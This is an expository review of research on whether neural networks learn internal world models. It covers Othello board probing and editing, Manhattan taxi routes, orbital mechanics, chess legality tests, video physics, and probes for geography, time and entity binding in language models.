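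Requiring full visibility is a more serious restriction, since a software agent sees only one screen of a system and a camera sees only one side of a lorry. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, with a weaker guarantee, and to worlds that the agent sees only in part. It also explains that if every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities, in which case no procedure can recover them from the agent's behaviour.

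Both theorems show that an outsider could calculate the world's structure from an agent's behaviour, even if no simple probe could read it from the network's activations. Neither shows where in the network the model is, or whether the network plans with it. The theorems also differ in how much structure they imply. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal if it knows how likely each next state is, without knowing whether one part of that state causes another. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals, so an agent's success on many tasks in one setting does not guarantee that it will succeed when the setting changes.

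## Experiments in small worlds where the truth is known

Researchers know every fact behind a network's inputs when those inputs come from a board game, a street map or a simulated solar system, as they do with the hidden Markov models. A short program can compute where every piece stands after any list of moves, or the force on a planet at any moment, and researchers can compare the result with the network's activations and predictions. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the board game Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but still allows far too many different games for a network to memorise.

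### Decoding and editing an Othello board

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A game's record lists only the square where each new disc is placed. A disc can therefore change colour several times without its square appearing in the record again, yet the colours of the discs determine which moves are legal.

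Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move from such records. The network received only sequences of arbitrary symbols, one for each of the 60 squares that are empty at the start, without the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network. They then trained another copy on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on games it could not have memorised. Different move orders can lead to the same board, though, so some of the positions may have appeared in training.

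Researchers trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%. The same kind of probe was still wrong at least 25% of the time on the untrained network, whose activations also carry information about the moves, so the probe was not simply computing the board itself. Training had evidently put the board into a more accessible form.

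They then tested whether the network used it. For a given position, they chose one square and a new state for it, which gives a target board $B'$, and changed the activation $x$ in small steps that reduced the probe's error $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to that target:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Editing one layer was not enough, because the next layer partly restored the old colour from activations that the edit hadn't touched. The researchers therefore repeated the edit in every layer from the middle of the network onwards. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the edited board with the network's top $N$ predictions and counted wrong inclusions and omissions. The edits reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for boards that no legal game can reach. The result for unreachable boards is more persuasive,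 because the network cannot have recalled what usually follows a position that never occurs.

### A linear form, and seven language models

The failure of the linear probes depended on the labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", meaning the colours of the player about to move and the opponent. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% with the old labels.

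The labels matter so much because a linear probe can only add up weighted numbers. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opposing disc, and let $s$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then $ms$. If the network stores $m$, the probe can read it, but it can't multiply $m$ by a sign that changes with every move. Storing $m$ also suits the task, because the rules are the same for both players and one set of weights can then find legal moves for either.

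Editing also became simpler, because adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed a disc's colour as effectively as the earlier method. This edit left 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc, with 0.02 errors. Nanda and colleagues also traced part of the computation. In the first layer, attention gives later positions in the record information about which squares have been played. This step alone raises the accuracy of reading whether a square is empty from 76.8% to 98.9%.

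The board explains only part of what the network does. From about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule may suffice by then, because few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Edits to the board still changed the predictions in late positions, with an error of 0.112, so the network probably uses several methods at once.

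In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard repeated the experiment with GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven models chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on language often made performance worse. After training on 2,000 random games, GPT-2 made illegal moves 49% of the time if it had started from scratch and 74% if it had first been trained on text.

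Yuan and Søgaard also wanted evidence that didn't depend on probes, so they looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's. In one version, they didn't tell the algorithm which activations came from the same position. They report up to 99% accuracy for that version and consider it much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. That seems too generous, since all the models learned from the same records and their activations might line up because they encode the same moves or the same legal replies. As with the matching copies of Pythia-160M, a match between models doesn't show what their activations represent. Plots in which the moves fall into the layout of the board are more relevant, because they compare the activations with the board itself.

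### Valid directions from an incoherent map

A network can represent many individual facts correctly without those facts being consistent with one another. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested for this with taxi routes in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on sequences of directions through Manhattan, then had them produce routes from a given start to a given destination. The world state is the current intersection and the destination, and the street map determines which turns are possible. The models nearly always gave valid directions.

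The problem appeared when the researchers compared the model's predictions across routes. Suppose two routes end at different intersections, and a left turn is possible at only one of them. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, counts the model as distinguishing them if it gives the left turn a probability above 1% after one route and below 1% after the other. Recall is the share of real differences that the model's probabilities reflect, and precision is the share of differences in its probabilities that are real. Most single turns are easy to predict, so a model can get nearly all of them right and still score poorly on both measures.

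Vafa's team also drew the map that the generated routes implied. They fixed the intersections at their true places and added a nonexistent street only when no real street could account for a generated turn. Even with this lenient method, the map was incoherent. To test whether a model with the right map could have produced this result through occasional mistakes in writing out directions, the researchers added random errors to routes from the true map and reconstructed a map from those. Such errors did not explain the incoherence.

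The practical consequences appeared when the models had to handle detours. The researchers replaced some of the models' chosen turns with other legal turns, in the harshest version with the legal turn to which the model had assigned the lowest probability. Anyone with a correct map can find a new route from the next corner, but the models' navigation broke down. The problem had not shown up on ordinary routes because their sequences of turns were much like those in the training data.

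### Testing what a model carries over to new tasks

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) changes the task, whereas detours change only the route. A learner's inductive bias is the way it tends to extend a few examples to new inputs. If a network has learned to track the board in Othello, it should apply what it learns about one game to every other game that reaches the same board. The researchers call their test of this an inductive bias probe, but it trains the whole model on new examples, unlike probes that leave the model fixed.

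Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that an input $x$ leads to. The researchers gave every state a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model further on 100 labelled examples, and recorded its predictions $\hat m_D(x)$ for other inputs. They repeated this with 100 such datasets $D$. Two scores summarise the outcome:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(X) = \hat m_D(X') \mid \phi(X) = \phi(X')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(X) = \hat m_D(X') \mid \phi(X) \neq \phi(X')\big).$$

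R-IB is high if inputs that lead to the same state get the same prediction. D-IB is high if inputs that lead to different states tend to get different predictions. A model that always answered 1 would score perfectly on R-IB and fail D-IB completely, so neither score means much alone. Because the labels are random, even a perfect learner would give two different states the same prediction half the time. The researchers therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

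The simplest of their worlds is a line of five positions, where each token means a step left, a step right or staying put. From the left end, "right, right, left" and "right" both lead to the second position. If a model learns from one example that the first sequence has the label 1, it should predict 1 for the second too. After the transformer learned to predict the next token in this world, its R-IB was 0.483, although its top prediction was always legal. Legality is a weak test here because staying put is allowed everywhere.

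The results for the Othello transformer are harder to interpret. The table compares a network already trained on 20 million games with a network of the same design starting from random weights. The last three rows come from separate tests in which the networks learned to answer questions about the board.

| Measure | Random weights | Trained on Othello games |
|---|---|---|
| Same state, same prediction (R-IB) | 0.708 | 0.703 |
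| Different state, different prediction (D-IB) | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Accuracy: which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy: which half of the board has more black discs | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy: whether Black has more discs on the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Judged by the first two rows, learning Othello brought no benefit and even made the network worse at telling boards apart. But it greatly improved the network's answers to two of the three questions about the board, so training probably left some usable information about it. Vafa and colleagues emphasise that, across the five designs they compared, models with better scores on the bias test also did better on these questions. Even so, the transformer's own results still conflict with each other.

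Two features of the test help explain the conflict. The researchers found many games that reach identical boards by reordering the first ten moves, so the scores describe only early positions. The scores also depend on how much new data the model gets. With 500 labelled examples instead of 100, the Othello-trained transformer's R-IB fell to 0.578 and its D-IB rose to 0.853. The result therefore shows that the model has a weak tendency to use board state when generalizing from very small datasets, not that the network fails to represent the board.

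### Orbits without gravity

In the best-known experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a transformer with 109 million parameters learned from 10 million simulated solar systems to predict planets' next positions from the sequence of earlier ones. On systems outside its training data, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that the planets stay where they are.

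In this world the state consists of the planets' masses and their positions and velocities relative to the sun. The researchers trained the network further on simple functions of that state, and it extended them poorly. It gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They then trained it to predict the strength of the gravitational force, for which Newton's law gives

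$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. A program searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions, and the researchers repeated the search on five samples of solar systems. It found a different false law each time. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which contains neither the distance nor the second mass. A simple method that received the true state and the same training examples led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

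Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network generalizes from its training as if it built a separate law for each sample. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a search for a formula always returns one. If the predictions follow no compact law, chance differences between samples would be enough to produce five different formulas. In either case, the network did not make its excellent forecasts using a form of Newton's law that further training could easily use.

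In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined why and traced the first problem to how the network received its inputs. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token with a random starting vector, so nothing in the inputs indicated that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Even after training, a linear probe recovered a bin's position from its vector with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Circular orbits came out as blurred clouds, and a network that can't determine distances accurately can hardly compute a force that depends on them.

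Small experiments with waves in one dimension showed how the quality of the learned positions depends on the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the positions equally accurate. The alternative is to enter the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then accumulate as the network builds on its own predictions, sometimes until the predicted planet falls into the sun. Adding noise to the inputs during training largely fixed this.

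Even with accurate positions, the network did not compute forces when it could see 100 earlier steps. Probes on its activations recovered the shape of the orbit, such as the lengths of the ellipse's axes, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but recovered the force with an $R^2$ of only about 0.9. When the researchers let the network see only two steps, probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

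The mathematics of motion makes this plausible. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a(r_t)\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $a$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Two positions are enough for this calculation, but only if the network works out the acceleration. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue along it. The ellipse also gave better long-range predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise than a force estimated from two. So training for accuracy alone favours Kepler's geometry over Newton's law.

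Liu and colleagues show that the failure depended on choices about input and memory, and they largely confirm the original finding for a transformer with a long memory. Their positive result is narrower than Vafa's test. In their data, a single planet orbits a fixed sun and the gravitational strength is always the same, so the network never had to learn how gravity depends on mass. They relied on linear probes and did not show that the network could apply the force to a new task. They speculate that a network that computes forces would cope better with situations outside its training data.

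### Chess against an opponent that looks for mistakes

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) used chess, which has more complicated rules than Othello, to test models against a stricter standard than a low error rate. They call a model sound if the move it chooses is legal in every position that legal play can reach, so a single counterexample proves a model unsound. They trained 24 transformers of 86 million parameters each, one for each combination of six game collections and four training methods. Three of the collections contained random legal moves, and the other three contained games played by people or chess programs.

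On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest collections chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. The researchers then had each model play Black against an opponent that always picked the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. All 24 models made illegal moves against this opponent, and each model trained on random games did so in at least 97% of its games.

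Some models trained on good games looked much more reliable. One was trained on 16 million human games from Lichess, and the same opponent succeeded in fewer than 40% of games against it when they started from openings in its training data. After 60 random opening moves, 30 by each side, the success rate rose to 86%. For an opponent that moved at random, the rate rose from 11% to 50%. Balogh and Jelasity explain that the model looked reliable earlier because good play covers a narrow range of positions. A model that tends to make sensible moves steers the game towards familiar positions, so it seldom meets one that would expose a gap in what it has learned about the rules.

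Yuan and Søgaard's Othello results fit this explanation. GPT-2 made fewer illegal moves after training on the full championship collection (5.6%) than after training on 200,000 random games (13.6%), although the championship collection is smaller. Each version was tested on the kind of games it had trained on, and expert games are more alike than random ones, so the rate of legal moves in such a test partly measures how predictable the games are.

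Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the chess models used the board that a linear probe could read from them. An attack that chose moves to make the probe's board as inaccurate as possible was a poor way to force illegal moves. Training a model to track the board while predicting moves hardly improved the legality of its moves. When models trained on the largest collections made an illegal move under this attack, the move was legal on the decoded board in only 2% to 19% of cases, so the decoded board was usually accurate enough to rule the move out. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of the models the decoded board has no causal role in choosing the move.

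That conclusion does not necessarily contradict the Othello edits, because the two sets of experiments involved different layers. The chess probes read only the last layer, where the choice of move is nearly complete. In Othello, the effective edits began in the middle of the network, and the board decoded from the last layer was less accurate than the one decoded from the layer before it. The board in a chess model's last layer may be left over from earlier steps that did use it. The chess study also found that the directions in which the last layer would have to change to improve the board and to improve the move were almost at right angles. But two unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly always almost at right angles, so this result shows little more than that the two have no obvious link. Editing the board in the middle layers of the chess models would be a better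 test of whether the models use it.

Many of the models also became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models have no abstract representation of the board, since the rules of chess don't change at that point. But the failure may have a technical cause. Networks of this design usually rely on a learned vector for each position in the sequence, and the vectors for positions beyond the longest training game would never have been trained, so even a model that represented the board perfectly could fail there.

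### Simulated collisions on video

Video models face a harder version of the orbit problem because they receive pixels instead of coordinates. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a standard video generator could discover the laws of mechanics by watching videos. Their simulator could produce unlimited clips of untextured geometric shapes moving according to laws such as inertia and the conservation of energy. The researchers knew how each clip should continue, so they could measure how far the generated video departed from the correct motion.

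The models generalised perfectly when new clips came from the same range of conditions as the training clips. When a clip combined familiar elements in a new way, they improved with more data and larger models. When a clip lay outside the training range, they failed, and making them larger did not help. A law such as inertia holds at any speed, so a model that had learned it should have continued to work outside that range.

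Kang and colleagues found that the models instead copied the most similar training example. Similarity depended most on colour, then size, then velocity, then shape. By this ranking, a model that had seen only red balls and blue squares should treat a blue ball more like a blue square than a red ball. Colour has no effect on how objects move in the simulator, but it is a good guide to which training clip looks most similar, and that was enough to predict well until the combination of colour and motion changed.

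Later work finds the same problem in realistic scenes. *PhysRVG* (2026) describes collisions in which existing generators let objects tear, overlap or merge, and one clip in which a person appeared for no reason. It reports that training a video model with rewards for correct motion clearly improved rolling and collisions, as measured partly on the paper's own benchmark. *Apple-$\pi$* (July 2026), a benchmark, tests gravity, momentum and inertia separately and in combination. Video models generally did worse on the combined cases, where the outcome of one process sets the starting conditions of the next. For example, a ball that rolls off a table should begin its fall with the speed it had at the edge. The models also did worse on real footage than on simulated scenes, although the laws are identical, which suggests that they have trouble tracking the objects as well as applying the laws.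 *World Models* (June 2026), a survey, similarly concludes that current generators reproduce regularities that go with physical behaviour, such as falling objects and flowing liquids, but that nothing forces them to obey the laws.

### Why states with the same legal moves merge

Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues suspected that their networks treated such boards as the same, so they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. For the Othello-trained transformer, it was 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed. All five network designs had a higher D-IB for pairs with different legal moves, both in Othello and on the line of five positions. The researchers also trained networks to output the complete board. The boards they produced often contained mistakes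 but still implied the correct legal moves.

There is no theoretical reason that networks must merge these states, and the small transformer trained on random-random-XOR kept such states separate. But that process has only 36 belief states, so representing all of them takes little capacity, whereas Othello has an enormous number of possible boards.

The most likely explanation is that the last layer is trained only to help predict the next move. In games of random moves, the best prediction spreads the probability evenly over the legal moves, so the final activation needs to contain only the set of legal moves. Because a transformer can reread the game at the next step, the full board can remain in the middle layers, where Nanda and colleagues found it, while the legal moves dominate at the end. Training on a hundred new examples with random labels changes a network only a little, and the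 network probably learns to associate the labels with whatever is most prominent near the output.

On this account, the networks treat boards that currently allow the same moves alike when they are applied to a new task, but may still distinguish those boards internally. The recurrent networks in the same comparison support this account. They can't reread earlier moves, yet they chose legal Othello moves more than 99% of the time, which would be hard if their summaries of the game had discarded every difference between such boards. They still showed the gap, with scores of 0.521 and 0.798 for the simplest design. A more direct test would attach the new task to a middle layer of a transformer and see whether the gap shrinks.

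Merging is harmless when the task is to list legal moves. It becomes a problem when someone retrains the network on only a few examples to answer a question that depends on the rest of the state, such as who is winning. Vafa and colleagues found that D-IB rose with the size of the new dataset, which suggests that more examples reduce the problem.

### From small worlds to large models

The Othello edits show that training on sequences can produce more than a list of surface correlations, because at least one network trained to predict moves formed a representation of the board and used it. They don't show how often this happens in large language models, since small worlds give a learner unusually good conditions. The 20 million random games were complete and free of errors, and covered the possible positions far more evenly than strategic play would. When Li and colleagues trained the same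 design on championship games, their probe's error fell only to 9.4%, compared with 1.7% for random games. The championship collection was also much smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strategy. Ordinary text covers the world less evenly than either set of games covers Othello, and much of it leaves out or misstates the facts.

It is just as hard to generalize from the failures to large language models. The orbit, taxi and chess networks each learned from a single kind of data, whereas a large language model is trained on physics textbooks, chess manuals and descriptions of Manhattan. Liu and colleagues also switched a network from fitting ellipses to computing forces by shortening its memory, so it is risky to attribute one design's failure on one dataset to transformers in general.

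Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the orbit test on three large models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions along a planet's path and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Across five solar systems, most of the predictions were poor, and none of the formulas fitted to them was Newton's law. The models could surely have stated that law if asked. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to recognise the task rather than to apply what they had learned about gravity.

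## Reading described situations out of language models

Ordinary text rarely comes with a list of the facts behind it, so researchers studying language models either use public facts, such as a city's latitude, or write short texts whose facts they control, such as a list of who owns what. They then train probes to predict those facts from the model's activations. The probes often succeed, but they can score well for reasons that have little to do with the situation in the text.

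### What else can explain a probe's accuracy

Take four cities, Lima and Sydney in the southern hemisphere and Oslo and Cairo in the northern. Suppose a model's activation at each name is a vector of length 1 that is the same in every sentence and at right angles to the other three. A probe for the southern hemisphere can use the weights

$$w = v_{\text{Lima}} + v_{\text{Sydney}} - v_{\text{Oslo}} - v_{\text{Cairo}}.$$

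The product $w \cdot h$ is then 1 for the southern cities and −1 for the northern ones, so the probe is right about every new sentence that mentions one of them. This accuracy shows only that the activations identify the word, because the vectors contain no geography. If a coin toss had put Lima and Oslo in one group and Sydney and Cairo in the other, changing two signs would give a probe that is always right about those groups. If a fifth city, Perth, has a vector at right angles to the other four, $w \cdot h$ is 0 and the probe can do no better than guessing.

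*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) made random labels a standard check on probes. Its probes used activations from ELMo, an early language model, to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word in English text. In the control task, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, and its real score is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the control score to 80.6% but the real score only to 97.2%.

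An untrained network is another baseline. Hewitt and Liang put a network with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on its output found the right part of speech 96.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer. The difference in selectivity was much larger, with 20.6 points for the random network and 31.4 for the trained layer. The probe on the trained layer evidently depended less on recognising individual words.

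One weakness of control tasks is that accuracy on random labels depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that if accuracy depended only on the probe, as control tasks assume, the probe should learn the labels equally well from any activations. In practice, the probe must first recognise the word, which some activations make easier than others. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, and argues that this removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

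The random labels must also preserve any shortcut that a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies networks that track a changing state. Its control gives each input another input's whole sequence of labels. On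 the hardest task, tracking the order of three objects through repeated rearrangement, the control probes were right about 18% of the time, no better than guessing from position, while the real probes were right at least 94% of the time.

A probe that passes all these checks and also works on entities outside its training data has found a general pattern in the activations. Testing whether the model uses that pattern still requires a causal intervention, like the edits that changed the Othello network's moves.

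### Beakers, keys and chests

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, applied most of these checks to two older language models, BART and T5. They used two sets of texts. Each text in the first set, Alchemy, lists the contents of several beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green") and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The text implies the final contents but doesn't state them. The second set, TextWorld, consists of transcripts from simple text adventures in which a player moves through rooms, opens chests and picks up keys. The transcripts leave some facts undetermined, such as whether a key fits a door that the player hasn't tried.

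The researchers first trained both models further to continue such texts. They then fitted a linear probe that labels a proposition, such as "the chest is open", as true or false, or in TextWorld possibly unknown. The probe's input is the model's encoding of the proposition and the activations at the words for the object in question. For a beaker, those words come from the opening description, which precedes all the instructions. The activation at "the first beaker" can still reflect a later instruction to drain it, because the part of BART and T5 that processes the input attends in both directions.

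The table gives the percentage of beakers, game objects (or pairs of objects) and whole situations for which every proposition was read out correctly.

| Source of the prediction | One beaker | All beakers | One game object or pair | Whole game situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 with further training | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5 without it | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
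| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The scores for single objects are less impressive than they look, because simple guesses also score well. The probe's 75.5% for a beaker is only about 13 points better than assuming that nobody touched it, and always naming the most frequent state is right for 81.8% of game objects. The scores for whole situations are better evidence, because neither baseline nor the random network comes close to the probe's 53.8% in the games. The probe still got something wrong in nearly half of the games and in most of the beaker texts.

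Li and colleagues also tested where in the text the information is. A beaker's state could be read almost only from the words describing that beaker, and best from the colour word. In the games, the information was evidently spread over much of the text, since reading an object's state from the mention of a different, randomly chosen object lowered T5's score for whole situations only from 53.8% to 50.4%.

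To test whether the models use these states, the researchers wrote two texts with the same opening description. In one, the last instruction empties the first beaker, and in the other it empties the second. They took the activations from the first text and replaced the second beaker's activations with those from the second text. The mixed activations correspond to no actual text, but if they encode the beakers' states, the model should continue as if both beakers were empty. In T5, 75.4% of the continuations made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unmixed texts. For BART, the figure rose from about 20% to 57.7%. So the models use the states to some extent, at least in the artificially generated instructions that this test required. Li and colleagues leave open whether a model's mistakes come from errors in the states it encodes.

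### Maps and timelines

A city's location doesn't depend on the story that mentions it, so a model can learn it during training. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) tested for such knowledge in Llama-2, a family of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Gurnee and Tegmark ran 39,585 place names from around the world through the models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activation at each name's last token. For the largest model, the $R^2$ on names the probes had not seen was 0.911 for these places, 0.835 for the year of death of historical figures, and only 0.359 for locations within New York City, most of which are obscure. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better.

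Gurnee and Tegmark raise an important objection themselves. Suppose the model has one feature $f_c$ for each country, equal to 1 if the place is in country $c$ and 0 otherwise. A probe can then compute

$$\text{latitude} \approx \sum_c \text{lat}_c\, f_c,$$

where $\text{lat}_c$ is the average latitude of country $c$. Every place would land in the middle of its country, and the probe would be quite accurate. But the model would represent only which country a place is in. The layout of the countries would be in the probe, which learned it from the coordinates in its training data.

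Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place, the error is the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. Leaving out countries raised the largest model's error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, since the model might also have features for larger regions that include the missing country.

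Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, takes the objection much further by testing how much of the map can be recovered without a language model. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words tend to occur near a given word. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted the same kind of probe to the averages. It predicted coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59, against about 0.87 for the activations of Llama-2-7B. Places in the same country share a language, institutions and neighbours, so their names appear near similar words.

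Much of Llama-2's advantage came from identifying the right country. Assigning each place the average position of its true country gives an $R^2$ of about 0.96, higher than any of the models, so a high $R^2$ is weak evidence of accurate positions within countries. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for one set of static vectors. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, predictions from every kind of vector, including Llama-2's activations, were worse than using the missing continent's average position.

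Barenholtz also tried static vectors that each belong to one Wikipedia article, which removes any doubt about which Springfield a name refers to. These vectors reached an $R^2$ of 0.79, about the same as Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, but their median error was 2,448 kilometres, about twice Pythia's 1,192. The article vectors also had the advantage of coming from Wikipedia, the source of the place names.

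Barenholtz's results show that accurate decoding isn't enough to infer an internal map, but they don't show that Llama-2 has no map. After Barenholtz removed from its activations everything that a linear function of the country could predict, a new probe on the remainder still ordered places within their countries, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude, so the activations contain some finer geography. Gurnee and Tegmark also intervened on single neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model. Fixing one neuron at different values changed the decade the model gave for a famous song, film and book. Switching off another made the model worse at completing phrases such as "one of the tallest active volcanoes in" with "Europe". The model therefore uses some information about time and place, but neither study tests whether it uses coordinates for anything that would require a map, such as comparing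 distances.

### Linking an attribute to its owner

When a text says "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome", a model can represent both names and both cities correctly and still mix up who lives where. It can't rely on facts learned in training, because another text may swap the cities. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) describes a mechanism that solves this problem with tags called binding IDs.

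1. The activation at "Alice" comes to represent the name together with a tag, say 0. The activation at "Paris" represents the city together with the same tag.
2. "Bob" and "Rome" both get the tag 1.
3. When a question mentions Alice, the model answers with the city whose tag matches hers.

Feng and Steinhardt write $\Gamma_E(e, k)$ for the activation of entity $e$ with tag $k$, and $\Gamma_A(a, k)$ for the activation of attribute $a$ with tag $k$. Two kinds of patching can test their account. Replacing the activation at "Alice" with the activation at the first name in another text, say "Carol", should make the model act as if Carol lived in Paris, because Carol's activation also carries the tag 0. They call this property factorizability. The second property, position independence, means that swapping the positions of Alice's and Bob's activations doesn't change who lives where, because the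 tags link people to cities. They argue informally that a model with both properties must bind with tags like these. If so, changing the tag on Alice's activation to 1 and the tag on Bob's to 0 should make the model place Alice in Rome.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. In longer lists, looking up an item by its position worked well near the beginning and end but became imprecise in the middle. The models compensated by also finding "Paris" through its partner "Alice" (the lexical mechanism) and through a signal that points directly to "Paris" (the reflexive mechanism). A researcher who looks for only one of these signals could therefore conclude that a binding is missing when the model has it in another form.

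### When the answer contradicts the encoded binding

If a model gives the wrong answer about Alice, it may have lost the link between Alice and Paris, or it may still have the link but fail to use it. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) measured how often models fail to use a link they still have, testing 16 open models of 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt listed eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The pairs were random and new in every prompt, so the models could not know the answers from training. A linear probe read the activation at the end of the question.

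Fourteen models made enough mistakes to analyse. On the prompts they got wrong, the probe identified the correct action about 32% of the time on average, so it was wrong on most of them too. Guessing among the eight listed actions would be right 12.5% of the time, or 14% if the guess excluded the model's wrong answer. When the researchers kept the list the same and asked about each noun in turn, the probe's answer changed to match the noun about half of the time on average, so it did not depend only on which actions were listed or which came last.

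Disagreement between the probe and the model can help detect the model's errors. Let $p$ be the probe's confidence in its own answer. The score is $p$ if the probe and the model give the same answer and $-p$ if they differ, so a low score suggests an error. The score detected wrong answers with an AUROC 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence. The probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's, because the probe is often confident and right when the model is wrong. The disagreement score's AUROC was only 0.025 higher than that of a simpler detector, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers and needs no access to activations. That difference could be chance.

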